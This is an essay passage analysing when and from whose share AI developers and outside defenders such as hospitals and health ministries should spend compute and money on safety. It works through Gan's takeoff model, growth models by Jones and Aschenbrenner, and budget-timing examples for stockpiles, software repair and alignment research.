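China is the most common example. The AI Futures Project estimates that American developers are four to eight months ahead, but that China would need about a year to catch up if the Americans stopped completely, because Chinese companies learn so much from American models and methods. If American developers only slowed down, Chinese companies would still have less to copy. The project would let American companies speed up again if China were about to overtake them. That makes sense only if officials can tell in time that this is about to happen, and they would have to judge the abilities of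 foreign models that may not have been released.

### Defenders outside the company

The developer chooses what work a reserved safety share does, as with the hundred AI workers in Cotra's example, so the share gives a water utility or a health ministry no AI labor of its own. It can also reduce the AI labor they are able to buy. Suppose a company serves customers with 40 percent of its compute and the rule makes it move a quarter of that to safety. If customers spend as much as before, the price of inference will rise by a third, and a hospital with a fixed budget will get a quarter less inference.

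Some features of the AI Futures Project's plans would help outsiders more directly. Publishing safety research would let other organizations reuse the methods. Companies could also meet the August plan's safety minimum by donating compute to outside AI safety nonprofits, though hospitals and most biodefense groups would not qualify. Another option in that plan would allow AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. Companies would then probably sell a new model before using it in their own research, whereas their staff now get to use new models first.

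For most outside defenders, however, the customers' share matters more than the safety share. In Larsen and Dean's example, compute for customers rises from 19 to 51 percent of the total. If customers' total spending stayed the same, the price of compute would fall by about 63 percent and a defender's budget would buy 2.7 times as much. In practice, the gain would be smaller because lower prices would attract other buyers, and it would apply only to models the defender is already allowed to use.

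## An economic model of who should pay for safety compute, and when

A rule that gives safety more compute must take it from customers or from capability research. The AI Futures Project's August plan would take it from capability research, while OpenAI did not name a source in its 2023 pledge. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, built a model to compare the two sources and to examine whether a developer should do the extra safety work early in the critical period or later, when it has more chips and better models.

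The model follows one developer from when AI can fully automate software engineering to when it beats top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed, this takes 18 months. Gan takes these milestones and the main judgments about danger from the AI Futures Project. A regulator decides how the developer divides its compute, aiming to minimize the chance of a catastrophe, meaning a permanent loss of human control over AI.

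### How capability, danger and knowledge grow

Let *x* be the share of compute that goes to capability research, *s* the share for safety research and *i* the share that serves customers. Each chip does one of these jobs at a time, so

*x* + *s* + *i* = 1.

At full speed, the shares of all compute are 50, 5 and 45 percent. The 5 percent for safety is close to what Anthropic's figures suggest for that company.

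Capability, *F*, rises from 0 at the start of the 18 months to 1 at the end. It advances at the pace

φ(*F*) × (*xK*)<sup>ε</sup>.

Here *K* is the developer's total compute, which doubles every six months. The term φ(*F*) is the research productivity of the current models, which rises tenfold by the end because better models do better research. The exponent ε sets how strongly the pace responds to compute. Gan uses ½, close to the 0.45 in Greenblatt's formula.

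If ε is ½, halving the research share cuts the pace to about 71 percent of what it would have been, and the developer would finish in month 22 instead of month 18. The delay would be 7.5 months if the stock of chips were fixed, but new chips keep arriving and make up for much of the loss.

Each month that a developer spends at a given level of capability carries a risk, because a model in use has repeated chances to escape control. Each step up in capability carries a separate risk, because training a stronger model is itself dangerous. A developer that slows down still takes the same steps, but it spends more months at each level and so accumulates more of the monthly risk.

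Safety research builds a stock of knowledge, *S*, that reduces both. The danger in any month is

[*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × pace] × *e*<sup>−*S*</sup>,

where *h* is the monthly risk at capability *F* and *k* is the risk per step. Raising *S* by about 0.69 halves the danger, and because knowledge doesn't wear out in the main version of the model, it halves all later danger too.

More compute makes *S* grow faster, but with diminishing returns. Gan assumes that half of the learning at full speed needs no dedicated compute, since a developer learns something by studying the models it has deployed. The other half grows with the square root of the safety share. Doubling that share from 5 to 10 percent therefore speeds up learning by only about a fifth, and quadrupling it to 20 percent does so by half.

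If the developer moves at full speed, the total chance of catastrophe is 75 percent. Three-quarters of the danger comes in the second half of the capability range, which the developer crosses in about the last three months.

### How much customers may lose

The regulator could reduce the danger further by giving nearly all the compute to safety, so Gan adds two limits. No level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late, a limit that represents the risk of a rival overtaking the developer. Customers may also lose only a fixed amount of service, which in the main case is 11.5 percent of what they would have received over the 18 months, or about two months of average service.

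The value of service grows with the square root of customers' compute, adjusted for the quality of the models. Customers give up their least valuable uses first, so cutting their compute by 22 percent reduces the value they receive by only 11.5 percent. The regulator can therefore lower their share of compute from 45 to 35.2 percent for the whole period and raise the safety share from 5 to 14.8 percent.

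### Customers or capability research

If the compute for safety comes out of customers' share, every level of capability still arrives on its original date, but customers have less AI labor in the meantime. If it comes out of capability research instead, customers keep their share but wait longer for better models.

Taking compute from research rather than from customers gives knowledge more time to build up before each dangerous level arrives, but it also exposes the developer to each level for longer. In Gan's main case the first effect is larger, and a point of compute taken from research removes 25 percent more danger than a point taken from customers. But if safety research were less than about a sixth as productive as Gan assumes, the longer exposure would outweigh the extra knowledge.

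How much customers lose depends on whether they can use the chips that are freed after the 18 months, when Gan assumes that the developer stops capability research and frees half of its chips. If customers can use all of these chips at once, their share jumps from 45 to 95 percent. Each percentage point taken from research delays that jump by about three days, and customers lose so much service during the delay that taking the compute from them in the first place is cheaper. If customers can't use the freed chips, perhaps because the developer built the cluster for training, their share stays at 45 percent. They then lose much less from the delay, and capability research is the cheaper source.

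If customers' share of compute after the finish will be above the break-even point of 63.5 percent, the extra safety compute should come only from customers' compute. Below that point, some of it should come from capability research too.

Gan concludes that safety compute should come from customers' share because customers have so much to gain later. Gan compares taking compute from customers with taking it from capability research by how much service customers lose, and they lose a lot if slower research delays a large gain. The conclusion depends on the developer stopping when it reaches the final milestone. A company that kept going toward still stronger AI would free few chips for customers, so it would have more reason to take safety compute from capability research.

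The answer also depends on how much service customers may lose. The table gives the lowest chance of catastrophe that Gan found under each cap on that loss, starting from 75 percent, with plans that can change the shares up to 11 times.

| Service customers may lose | Only customers pay | Research may also pay, and customers can use the freed chips | Research may also pay, and customers cannot use them |
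|---|---|---|---|
| 11.5% | 51.0% | 51.0% | 50.1% |
| 34.5% | 36.0% | 33.9% | 28.2% |
| 69.1% | 30.0% | 21.1% | 14.5% |

Allowing safety compute to be taken from research makes almost no difference under the smallest cap, but it reduces the danger much further under the largest, even if customers can use all the freed chips. At the largest cap, customers have so little compute left that each further loss hurts them a great deal.

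Which source is cheaper also depends on research's share of compute. If research takes more than about 64 percent of compute at full speed, a cut slows it relatively little, and research is the cheaper source even if customers can use every freed chip. If it takes less than 42 percent, customers are the cheaper source even if they can use none of the freed chips. Anthropic's accounts put at least 73 percent of compute spending outside paying customers, which Gan reads as pointing to capability research. That figure includes free users, so the true research share could still be below 64 percent.

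### Why early safety work is worth more

Under the 11.5 percent cap, keeping the safety share at 14.8 percent lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 57.7 percent. Front-loading, or spending more of the safety budget early in the critical period than late, lowers it further at the same cost to customers. A plan that gives safety 25.8 percent of compute until capability reaches 0.3, then returns it to 5 percent, lowers the chance to 52.1 percent. The best plan Gan found lowers it to 51 percent by starting with more than a third of compute in safety and reducing the share step by step to 5 percent at the halfway point of capability. If the chance at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, the same approach lowers it to about 14 percent.

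Knowledge is worth more the earlier it arrives, because it reduces all the danger still to come. Suppose researchers make a discovery that halves all later danger. If they make it on the first day, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 percent to 50 percent. (Surviving the full danger means surviving both halves of it, and two 50 percent chances multiply to 25 percent.) If they make it in the last week, it helps very little because most of the danger has already passed.

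The table applies Gan's equations to this example over the full-speed schedule. The last column gives the value of the service customers lose when the regulator takes one point of compute from them, relative to that value in month 0.

| Month of the discovery | Danger still to come | Overall chance of catastrophe | Cost of taking a point from customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% | 1 |
| 6 | 97% | 51% | 1.6 times |
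| 12 | 89% | 54% | 2.7 times |
| 15 | 76% | 58% | 4 times |
| 17 | 48% | 65% | 6.1 times |

For most of the first year, a delay in the discovery matters little because so much of the danger comes at the end. The stronger reason to start early is that customers lose less. One percent of the developer's compute is four times as many chips in month 12 as in month 0, and each chip runs a better model. The regulator can therefore take a large share from customers at the start with little loss to them, but taking the same share in the final months would be a heavy loss.

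The "early" phase lasts for most of the 18 months, since capability takes about 12 months to reach 0.3 and about 15 to reach 0.5. The plan that switches at 0.3 therefore keeps its high safety share for two-thirds of the period. It uses about 5 percent less chip time on safety than the constant plan, because it uses less when the developer has the most chips. But from month 12 onward, it holds the danger at about half of the full-speed level, while under the constant plan the danger is 69 percent of that level in month 12 and 57 percent at the end.

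### What the numbers depend on

Gan presents the probabilities as assumptions, not forecasts. The 75 percent figure comes from the AI Futures Project. Gan also uses a judgment from the project to set how productive safety research is, reading it to mean that a 12-month pause at the start, with safety research continuing, would lower the chance of catastrophe to 40 percent. Under that assumption, the best front-loaded plan paid for by customers would leave a 51 percent chance. The plan would leave a 58 percent chance if the pause lowered the chance only to 50 percent, and a 43 percent chance if the pause lowered it to 30 percent.

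Front-loading removes about half of the accumulated danger whether the chance at full speed is 75, 25, 10 or 5 percent, and the 63.5 percent threshold stays the same. So a reader who thinks 75 percent is far too high can still use the comparison between customers and research.

A stronger objection is that safety research may not work. If it is only a quarter as productive and the underlying danger is unchanged, the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 98 percent, and giving safety 14.5 percent of compute throughout lowers it only to 97 percent. The main case also assumes that the danger ends when the developer finishes, perhaps because an AI that surpasses top experts and remains under control can help align its successors. If the monthly risk instead continues at a quarter of its final level and fades as knowledge grows, the same plan leaves an 85 percent chance of catastrophe.

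Gan also tested whether a regulator could choose a constant plan before knowing how well safety research works, using 13 versions of the model that varied things like the productivity of safety research and whether its results carry over to stronger models. With the 11.5 percent cap and customers able to use the freed chips, a 14.5 percent safety share paid for by customers was the best constant plan in all ten versions where safety work did not also improve capability. In the other three, a better-informed regulator could have lowered the chance of catastrophe by up to 5.9 percentage points more. Safety work that also improves capability therefore makes it harder to choose a safety share, and auditors would also have trouble classifying it.

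Another important assumption in the main case is that safety learning depends on the share of compute that safety receives, not on the amount. By month 18 the developer has eight times as many chips as at the start, but it learns no more per month from a 5 percent share than it did before. Better AI researchers do not speed up safety learning either.

This leaves out the main argument for waiting, which is that later AI labor gets more done. Gan does work out how fast safety research would have to improve before a developer should raise the safety share relative to the customers' share over time. The improvement has to outpace both the growth in the value of customers' compute and the decline in the danger still ahead. On the full-speed schedule, safety research would have to improve by about 7 percent a month at the start, doubling every nine or ten months, and by about 14 percent a month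 by month 12, doubling every five.

If the productivity of safety research doubles every six months, growing about 12 percent a month, the developer should raise safety's share of compute relative to customers' for roughly the first ten months and lower it after that. Some waiting is worthwhile in this case, but the developer's use of compute for safety should still peak well before the end. Gan's test used only a threefold improvement over 18 months, which is too slow to justify any waiting.

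The result also depends on the square root in the value of service. If extra compute loses its value to customers more slowly, with an exponent of 0.75 instead of 0.5, the threshold falls to 43 percent and the compute should come from customers in both cases. With an exponent of 0.25, the threshold rises above 100 percent and the compute should come from capability research, regardless of how much customers can use. Gan notes that short-run estimates of how buyers respond to token prices imply an exponent near zero, though buyers may respond more over a longer period. This evidence favors taking the compute from research.

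### One developer and its customers

The model covers a single developer that obeys the regulator and has no aims of its own. The 12-month deadline stands in for rivals, so the model doesn't include their responses. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a companion paper by Gan, adds competing developers to the model. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) applies the model to agreements between countries.

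A developer loses some of its lead over rivals if it takes compute from capability research. It can keep its lead by taking the compute from customers instead, but they may move to a competitor. Under the plan that switches at 0.3, customers' share of compute falls from 45 to 24 percent for about a year. Total compute grows so fast that customers would have as much as before in less than six months, but a rival without such a rule could offer them almost twice as much.

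Losing customers could also slow the growth of compute. Gan takes the doubling every six months as given, but a real developer relies partly on revenue and investors to pay for new chips. A company that cut its sales in the first months might have fewer chips later, including for safety.

Some customers are defenders, such as a hospital that uses AI labor to patch its software. The model treats all service to customers alike, so an hour of this work counts the same as an hour spent writing advertisements. In the model, only the developer's own safety research reduces the danger. In practice, taking compute from customers would leave these defenders with less AI labor. A regulator could exempt vetted defenders from the cut, but other customers would then have to give up more compute.

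### Growth models in which safety comes later

Economists had studied the tradeoff between safety and growth before Gan. Some of their best-known models have the opposite timing, with safety receiving a growing share of resources as society gets richer. *Life and Growth* (Jones 2013) starts with a model in which each generation can choose to do research that raises its consumption but has a small chance of killing everyone alive. The more a year of life is worth compared with a year's consumption, the less risk people should accept.

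That ratio depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its appeal, which Jones measures with a number, γ. For γ = 2 the ratio is

*ūc* − 1,

where *c* is consumption and *ū* is a constant that reflects how good it is to be alive. Suppose that someone who consumes $20,000 a year values a year of life at $80,000, or four times as much. If consumption doubles to $40,000, the ratio rises from four to nine, and a year of life is worth $360,000. For a 2 percent rise in consumption, this person would have accepted about a 0.5 percent chance of death before but only about 0.2 percent now.

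In a fuller version, society divides its scientists between ideas that raise consumption and ideas that save lives. As life gets safer, scientists have fewer deaths left to prevent, but each life is worth more. If γ is high enough, the rising value of life outweighs the falling number of preventable deaths, and nearly all scientists eventually work on saving lives. Jones uses the link between health spending and death rates to estimate this threshold at about 1.3. As evidence of the shift toward saving lives, Jones points out that health's share of American research spending rose from about 7 percent in 1960 to about 25 percent in 2007, though other causes could explain the rise.

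*Existential Risk and Growth* (Aschenbrenner, 2019) extends this approach to catastrophes that could end civilization. In the model, total consumption raises the risk and total safety spending lowers it. In an illustrative run, about 95 percent of workers outside research produce consumption goods today, and the chance of catastrophe is about 0.1 percent a year. The risk keeps rising for a while as the economy grows, then falls as a richer society moves workers, and later scientists, into safety.

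Gan identifies three assumptions behind the different timing.

| | Gan | Jones and Aschenbrenner |
|---|---|---|
| Value of extra goods or services as people get more of them | Falls slowly, and a loss counts equally at every date | Falls fast in the cases where safety's share grows most |
| How long the danger lasts | Until the end of the takeoff, 18 months at full speed | Indefinitely |
| What safety learning depends on | The share of compute | The number of scientists, which grows |

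The first assumption matters most. Gan's square root corresponds to a γ of ½, and with a γ that low, safety's share would shrink over time in Jones's model too. If the value of service instead grew with the logarithm of compute, losing a tenth of their compute would hurt customers equally whether they had a thousand chips or a million, so taking a given share later would no longer hurt them more. If the value leveled off even faster, taking that share later would hurt them less, and the best plan could put more of the safety work late.

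Changing either of the other assumptions alone does not reverse Gan's answer. If some danger continues after the finish, late knowledge is worth more, and the best plan lowers the safety share more slowly. If the compute-using part of safety learning grows with the square root of the actual amount of compute, growth in chips helps safety and customers equally, so it no longer favors early work. Early work would still be favored, though, because better models would make customers' compute more valuable over time and the danger ahead would be shrinking.

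Societies in the growth models also take decades or centuries to become rich enough to spend heavily on safety, whereas a developer in Gan's model has 18 months at full speed. The growth models don't imply that stopping progress is safe, either. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* that if dangerous technology already exists, faster development can lower the total risk by bringing solutions sooner and by making people richer and so more willing to pay for safety.

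For AI in particular, Jones (2025) finds in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year on reducing the risk is justified in most of the cases considered, even if people place no value on future generations. Jones does not recommend waiting to get richer first.

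## How much defensive work scarcity moves to an earlier date

Gan's case for front-loading concerns a developer that is certain to have chips and models later. A hospital network, a charity or a health ministry can't count on having access to AI later. In two years its money may buy ten times as much AI labor as today, or developers may refuse to sell it any. It has to decide how much to spend now, even though most of what it buys will probably be cheaper later.

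### Splitting a budget between now and later

Suppose a defender has $9 million, and each million buys one unit of defense if spent now or ten units if spent later. With probability *p*, the defender will lose access to AI labor, and any money it has saved will buy nothing. Additional defense is worth less and less, because defenders usually fix the worst weaknesses first. Suppose, then, that the value of defense is the square root of the number of units, so four times as much defense is only twice as good. These numbers are illustrative.

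Let *e* be the share of the budget that the defender spends early. If it loses access, it has 9*e* units. If it keeps access, it has 9*e* + 90(1 − *e*) units, which simplifies to 9(10 − 9*e*). The expected value is

3 × [*p*√*e* + (1 − *p*)√(10 − 9*e*)].

Spending a little more early helps the defender if it loses access and hurts it otherwise. At the best share the two effects balance, which means that

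*p* / √*e* = 9(1 − *p*) / √(10 − 9*e*).

Squaring both sides and solving for *e* gives

*e* = 10*p*<sup>2</sup> / [81(1 − *p*)<sup>2</sup> + 9*p*<sup>2</sup>].

For a 50 percent chance of losing access, this is 2.5 / 22.5, or about 11 percent. For an 80 percent chance, it is 6.4 / 9, or about 71 percent. At 90 percent or more, the defender should spend everything early.

| Chance of losing access | Best early share | Value of the best plan | Value of saving everything |
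|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2% | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| 30% | 2% | 6.7 | 6.6 |
| 50% | 11% | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| 70% | 42% | 3.6 | 2.8 |
| 80% | 71% | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| 90% | 100% | 3.0 | 0.9 |

Modest scarcity therefore justifies only a modest early effort. Even with a 50 percent chance of losing access, the defender should spend $1 million now and save $8 million, which is only about 5 percent better than saving it all. But when scarcity is severe enough that the chance of losing access exceeds about 73 percent, the defender should spend more than half of its budget now. At 80 percent, spending everything now has a value of 3.0, close to the best possible, while saving everything has a value of only 1.9.

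These results depend heavily on the square-root assumption. If the value of defense were proportional to its amount, the defender would save everything unless its chance of losing access was above 90 percent. If each doubling of defense were worth the same amount, the best early share would be 56 percent at a 50 percent chance of losing access and 89 percent at an 80 percent chance. A defender that needs a basic level of protection whatever happens should therefore spend more early than the table suggests.

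### The case for waiting

The best argument for waiting is that a defender will rarely lose access to every model. Open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed models in early 2026. If companies keep releasing them with a similar lag, a defender that cannot get the best model in 2028 will still be able to run one better than anything on sale today. Its savings would then buy more defense than they do now, so it would have no reason to spend early.

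The best early share in this example is very sensitive to how much saved money can still buy after a defender loses access. Each million buys one unit today. With a 50 percent chance of losing access, the best early share drops to zero if each million saved would still buy a tenth of a unit after the loss. With an 80 percent chance, half a unit is enough to bring it to zero. So to justify spending early, a defender needs a reason to think that its fallback will be almost worthless, rather than merely worse than the best model.

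Early work can also become obsolete. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, 2025) gives the example of drug discovery. If AI will soon make the search for drugs dramatically faster, people who search by hand today only help patients until then, because AI's discoveries will far outnumber theirs.

The philosopher Toby Ord made a broader version of this argument in a 2014 post for the Global Priorities Project. He thought research on a specific risk could easily be worth less than a tenth as much if done then rather than later. People might pick the wrong risk or the wrong approach, do work someone else would have done anyway, or struggle with a problem that later tools would make easy. But Ord was writing about dangers he expected to be 25 to 35 years away. Defenders in late 2026 can already study AI agents that break into other companies' systems,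 so they are less likely to prepare for the wrong thing, though better tools are still a strong reason to wait.

At even odds, the formula gives a best early share of 1 / (*R* − 1), capped at 100 percent, where a later dollar buys *R* times as much defense as an early one.

| What changes | *R* | Best early share at even odds |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the early work becomes obsolete | 20 | 5% |
| Nothing | 10 | 11% |
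| Compute costs twice as much, or half of the later labor arrives too late to use | 5 | 25% |
| Compute costs four times as much | 2.5 | 67% |

A price rise can therefore move a lot of work to an earlier date even if developers keep selling to everyone. Compute rents in 2026 rose far too slowly for this. If they kept rising by 22 percent every half year, compute would be about 2.2 times as expensive after two years, but *R* would fall below five only if models improved no more than tenfold over the same period.

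### Losing access when it matters most

So far the example assumes that defense is equally valuable whether or not the defender loses access. But the same event may cause both the danger and the shortage, as happened with masks in 2020. A hospital could buy masks easily in a normal year, when it needed few of them. During an emergency, the whole world depends on the same limited foreign supply chains for masks (Center for Health Security, 2025).

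AI labor could become scarce just as the danger from AI increases. A developer far ahead of its rivals needs customers less, and its systems may also be improving dangerously fast. A wave of AI-driven attacks would make thousands of companies want the best security model in the same week. Governments are also most likely to restrict a model when it looks dangerous.

Suppose defense is worth four times as much if the defender loses access. At even odds, losing access then carries four times the weight of keeping it, as it would if the chance of losing access were 80 percent and defense were worth the same in both cases. This raises the best early share from 11 to 71 percent. If the chance of losing access is only 20 percent, the best early share rises from less than 1 percent to 11 percent. A defender that considers only the probability of losing access could spend far too little early.

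Defense can also be less valuable when AI labor for it is scarce. If the government withholds a code-breaking model from everyone, attackers lose it along with defenders. If that made defense half as valuable, the best early share at even odds would fall to 3 percent. This drop depends on attackers having no other source, such as a stolen copy or a foreign model of equal ability.

### Stockpiles, buildings and public agreement

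Some defenses take years to put in place, however good AI becomes. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that defenders should often specialize now in the work that AI will be worst at during the critical period. Her examples were physical infrastructure and stockpiles of protective equipment and vaccines. AI tends to improve fastest where success is quick to recognize. A developer can train a model on whether its code ran, or on whether people liked its white paper about pandemic defense. It is much harder to train one to manage the thousands of people and robots who would spend a year carrying out the paper's plan.

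Waiting to buy protective equipment also brings little gain. A dollar spent later may buy about as many respirators as a dollar spent early, or far fewer during a pandemic. In the example, if waiting brings no gain, the defender should spend the whole budget early, however small the chance of a shortage.

The United States had about 540 million disposable N95 respirators in its national stockpile in 2022. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Protecting U.S. Critical Infrastructure with Resilience Caches of Reusable Respirators*, that would barely last the country's 50 million essential workers ten days if each used one a day. Factories would need time to increase production. Many states have also begun to throw away equipment they bought in 2020, as it expires and paying to store it seems less worthwhile.

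Reusable respirators would help, because each can replace hundreds of disposable ones. *The four pillars*, a 2025 plan for defending against catastrophic pandemics, prices a half-face reusable respirator at $20 to $80, so one for every essential worker would cost $1 billion to $4 billion. BlueDot Impact, which helps people start work on AI safety and biosecurity, estimates that pandemic stockpiles for North America might cost $1 billion to $20 billion. It knew of fewer than ten people working on the problem full time.

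Stockpiled respirators would still work even if better designs made them outdated. An AI system might invent a cheaper respirator in 2028, and robots might build the factories for it faster than people could. *The four pillars* rates the protection of the older respirators at 100 to more than 1,000, compared with 10 to 100 for an N95. A buyer could also spread its purchases over several years to get newer models, at some risk of having too few respirators when they are needed.

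Public agreement takes a long time for different reasons. AI could help American and Chinese officials find a mutually beneficial deal to slow AI and work out how to enforce it, but Cotra expects people from both sides would still have to meet, discuss the deal and ratify it. Before that, the idea has to become familiar enough for officials to think of asking AI to work out the details, and she thinks this familiarity takes years to develop.

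MacAskill and Moorhouse add that some bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will win. Suppose one country thinks it has a 20 percent chance of ending up with all the power that advanced AI brings. It might prefer a guaranteed 20 percent share, which is worth about 45 percent as much as having everything under the square-root values used above, while the gamble is worth only 20 percent as much. Once that country has won, it has no reason to share, and more AI labor cannot bring back the earlier uncertainty.

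The groups that promote such agreements also need time to earn trust. *We need unhobbled donors*, a post on LessWrong, argues that institutions ideally need years to build a record with policymakers and the media, and that giving too early does little harm compared with giving too late. This argument is persuasive for policy organizations, but less so for laboratory work that AI could soon do at a tenth of the cost.

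### Software repair and alignment research

Software repair depends more heavily on AI labor, but much of that labor is already for sale. A defender can therefore repair the most urgent systems now, those that attackers can reach and that take a long time to update, and leave low-risk code until the work gets cheaper. For the urgent systems, a better model for finding flaws may come too late if attackers get it on the same day.

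In Project Glasswing, maintainers could not keep up with the flaws that Anthropic reported to them, so spending early money on people to check and install patches may help more than buying extra searches. Some equipment needs to be replaced, such as a water utility's old radio controllers that nobody can update. Replacing them is closer to building infrastructure than to writing code, and the utility should start before it knows exactly what flaws a future model will find.

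Alignment research probably depends most on later AI labor, though some parts depend on it much more than others. Later models should be far better at experiments with clear scores, and Claude agents have already beaten human researchers by a wide margin in one such experiment. David Demitri Africa argues that as carrying out research becomes cheap, the field should stop funding people mainly to implement ideas. He would instead fund researchers with good judgment about which problems matter, and the infrastructure they need to direct a lot of AI labor.

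A commenter on *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research*, a 2025 post, suggests work to do before the critical period. It includes developing methods for supervising AI researchers safely, working on problems that AI will struggle to speed up, such as policy and conceptual research, and working on problems that a few years of human effort could make manageable for AI. Supervision seems the most urgent, since a safety team cannot safely use much AI labor until it can check the results.

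Deep theory is a harder case, because each insight may depend on the one before. If a problem needs four successive steps and each takes at least three months, AI labor that arrives six months before a dangerous system can complete at most two, however many copies of the model are running. Ord accepted that such sequences are a reason to start early, but he was less sure of this than of his other arguments. In the business examples he knew, the head start needed was at most a couple of years. That is still longer than the twelve-month critical period Cotra expects by default.

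Other alignment work cannot move to an earlier date, because nobody can run experiments in 2026 on a model that a company will train in 2028. For this work, the threat of scarcity is a reason to arrange later access in advance, perhaps through a contract with the developer or a reserved share of its compute. Financial hedges can help defenders afford access, but they don't give defenders permission to use the model.

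### Preparing to use AI, and protecting access to it

The example also assumes that early and later work add together. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* contrasts this with a view in which human understanding multiplies what AI can do. On that view, people will increasingly manage AI researchers, and they will get more from them if they already understand the problem. If the defender is certain to have access later, spending $1 million of its $9 million early to build this understanding pays for itself as long as it makes the remaining $8 million at least 12.5 percent more productive.

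However, a team that spends its early budget learning to direct AI researchers will gain little from it if it later loses access to them. A patched server or a warehouse of respirators is useful either way. So the more a defender fears losing access, the more it should favor defenses that work without AI over learning to use AI.

Forethought argues for that second kind of spending, on the grounds that people can speed up particular AI tools instead of waiting for companies to build them. For example, they could collect data for training an AI forecaster or make a negotiation tool easier for officials to use. They could also persuade decision-makers in advance to give safety applications a large amount of compute as soon as AI can do the research. A gain of a few months could matter if a protective tool then arrives before the danger it protects against.

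This is a good reason to start early even if AI labor stays cheap. Starting early helps most with tools that companies have little commercial reason to build, since the market will probably supply a good coding assistant anyway. *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* argues that using AI for safety work should already be a priority. Using it now also helps teams learn which jobs they can safely postpone. A team could protect against losing access by making sure its data and software also work with open-weight models.

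Government agencies have a further reason to prepare. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that American and British civil servants who work on sensitive matters cannot easily use the most powerful models. Changing procurement rules, agreeing on confidentiality terms and training staff all take time. An agency that puts off this work until an emergency could be unable to use a model even if the developer is willing to sell it.

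Such preparation reduces the chance of losing access, which can be worth much more than doing some defensive work early. In the example, cutting that chance from 50 to 30 percent raises the value of the best plan from 5.0 to 6.7. The defender could spend up to $4 million of its $9 million on this without being worse off. A security team that can pass a developer's vetting with some paperwork and better controls should therefore do that first. The calculation doesn't apply to a defender that cannot become eligible, such as a foreign institute facing a nationality ban.

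### How fast should a funder spend?

In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) modeled how quickly a funder should spend its money if it wants artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities) to turn out well. The funder can buy research or influence over how developers build AI, and it earns a return on whatever it saves. In most of their scenarios, it should spend between 5 and 35 percent of its capital a year, while AI risk funders at the time were spending at most 3 percent. The highest rate applies if such AI is likely to arrive by about 2030 and is hard to make safe.

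The range of spending rates is wide enough to support very different plans. Without investment returns, a funder that spends 5 percent of its remaining money each year will have spent 14 percent of its original money after three years, and one that spends 35 percent a year will have spent 73 percent. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* describes another model, in which the best rate never exceeds 5 percent a year even if powerful AI arrives soon, but acknowledges that this model is wrong, though it might still be right in the ways that matter.

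Cook and Corlouer also considered a "fire alarm", in which the funder learns shortly beforehand when the AI will arrive. In their model, this raised the best rate of spending before the alarm, even though the funder would later learn when to spend. Their funder spends only 10 percent of its money during a six-month warning, or 20 percent during a one-year warning. A real foundation that could spend no faster would have to spend most of its money before the alarm or leave it unspent.

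Coefficient Giving has already moved its spending forward. It committed $168 million to AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it was on track for more than $1 billion in 2026. Its biosecurity grants rose from $30 million in 2024 to more than $150 million partway through 2026. It expects powerful AI sooner than it once did, and it wants organizations to be ready for a possible wave of new donations. Organizations need time to hire and plan, so it values money they receive now more than money they receive in two years.
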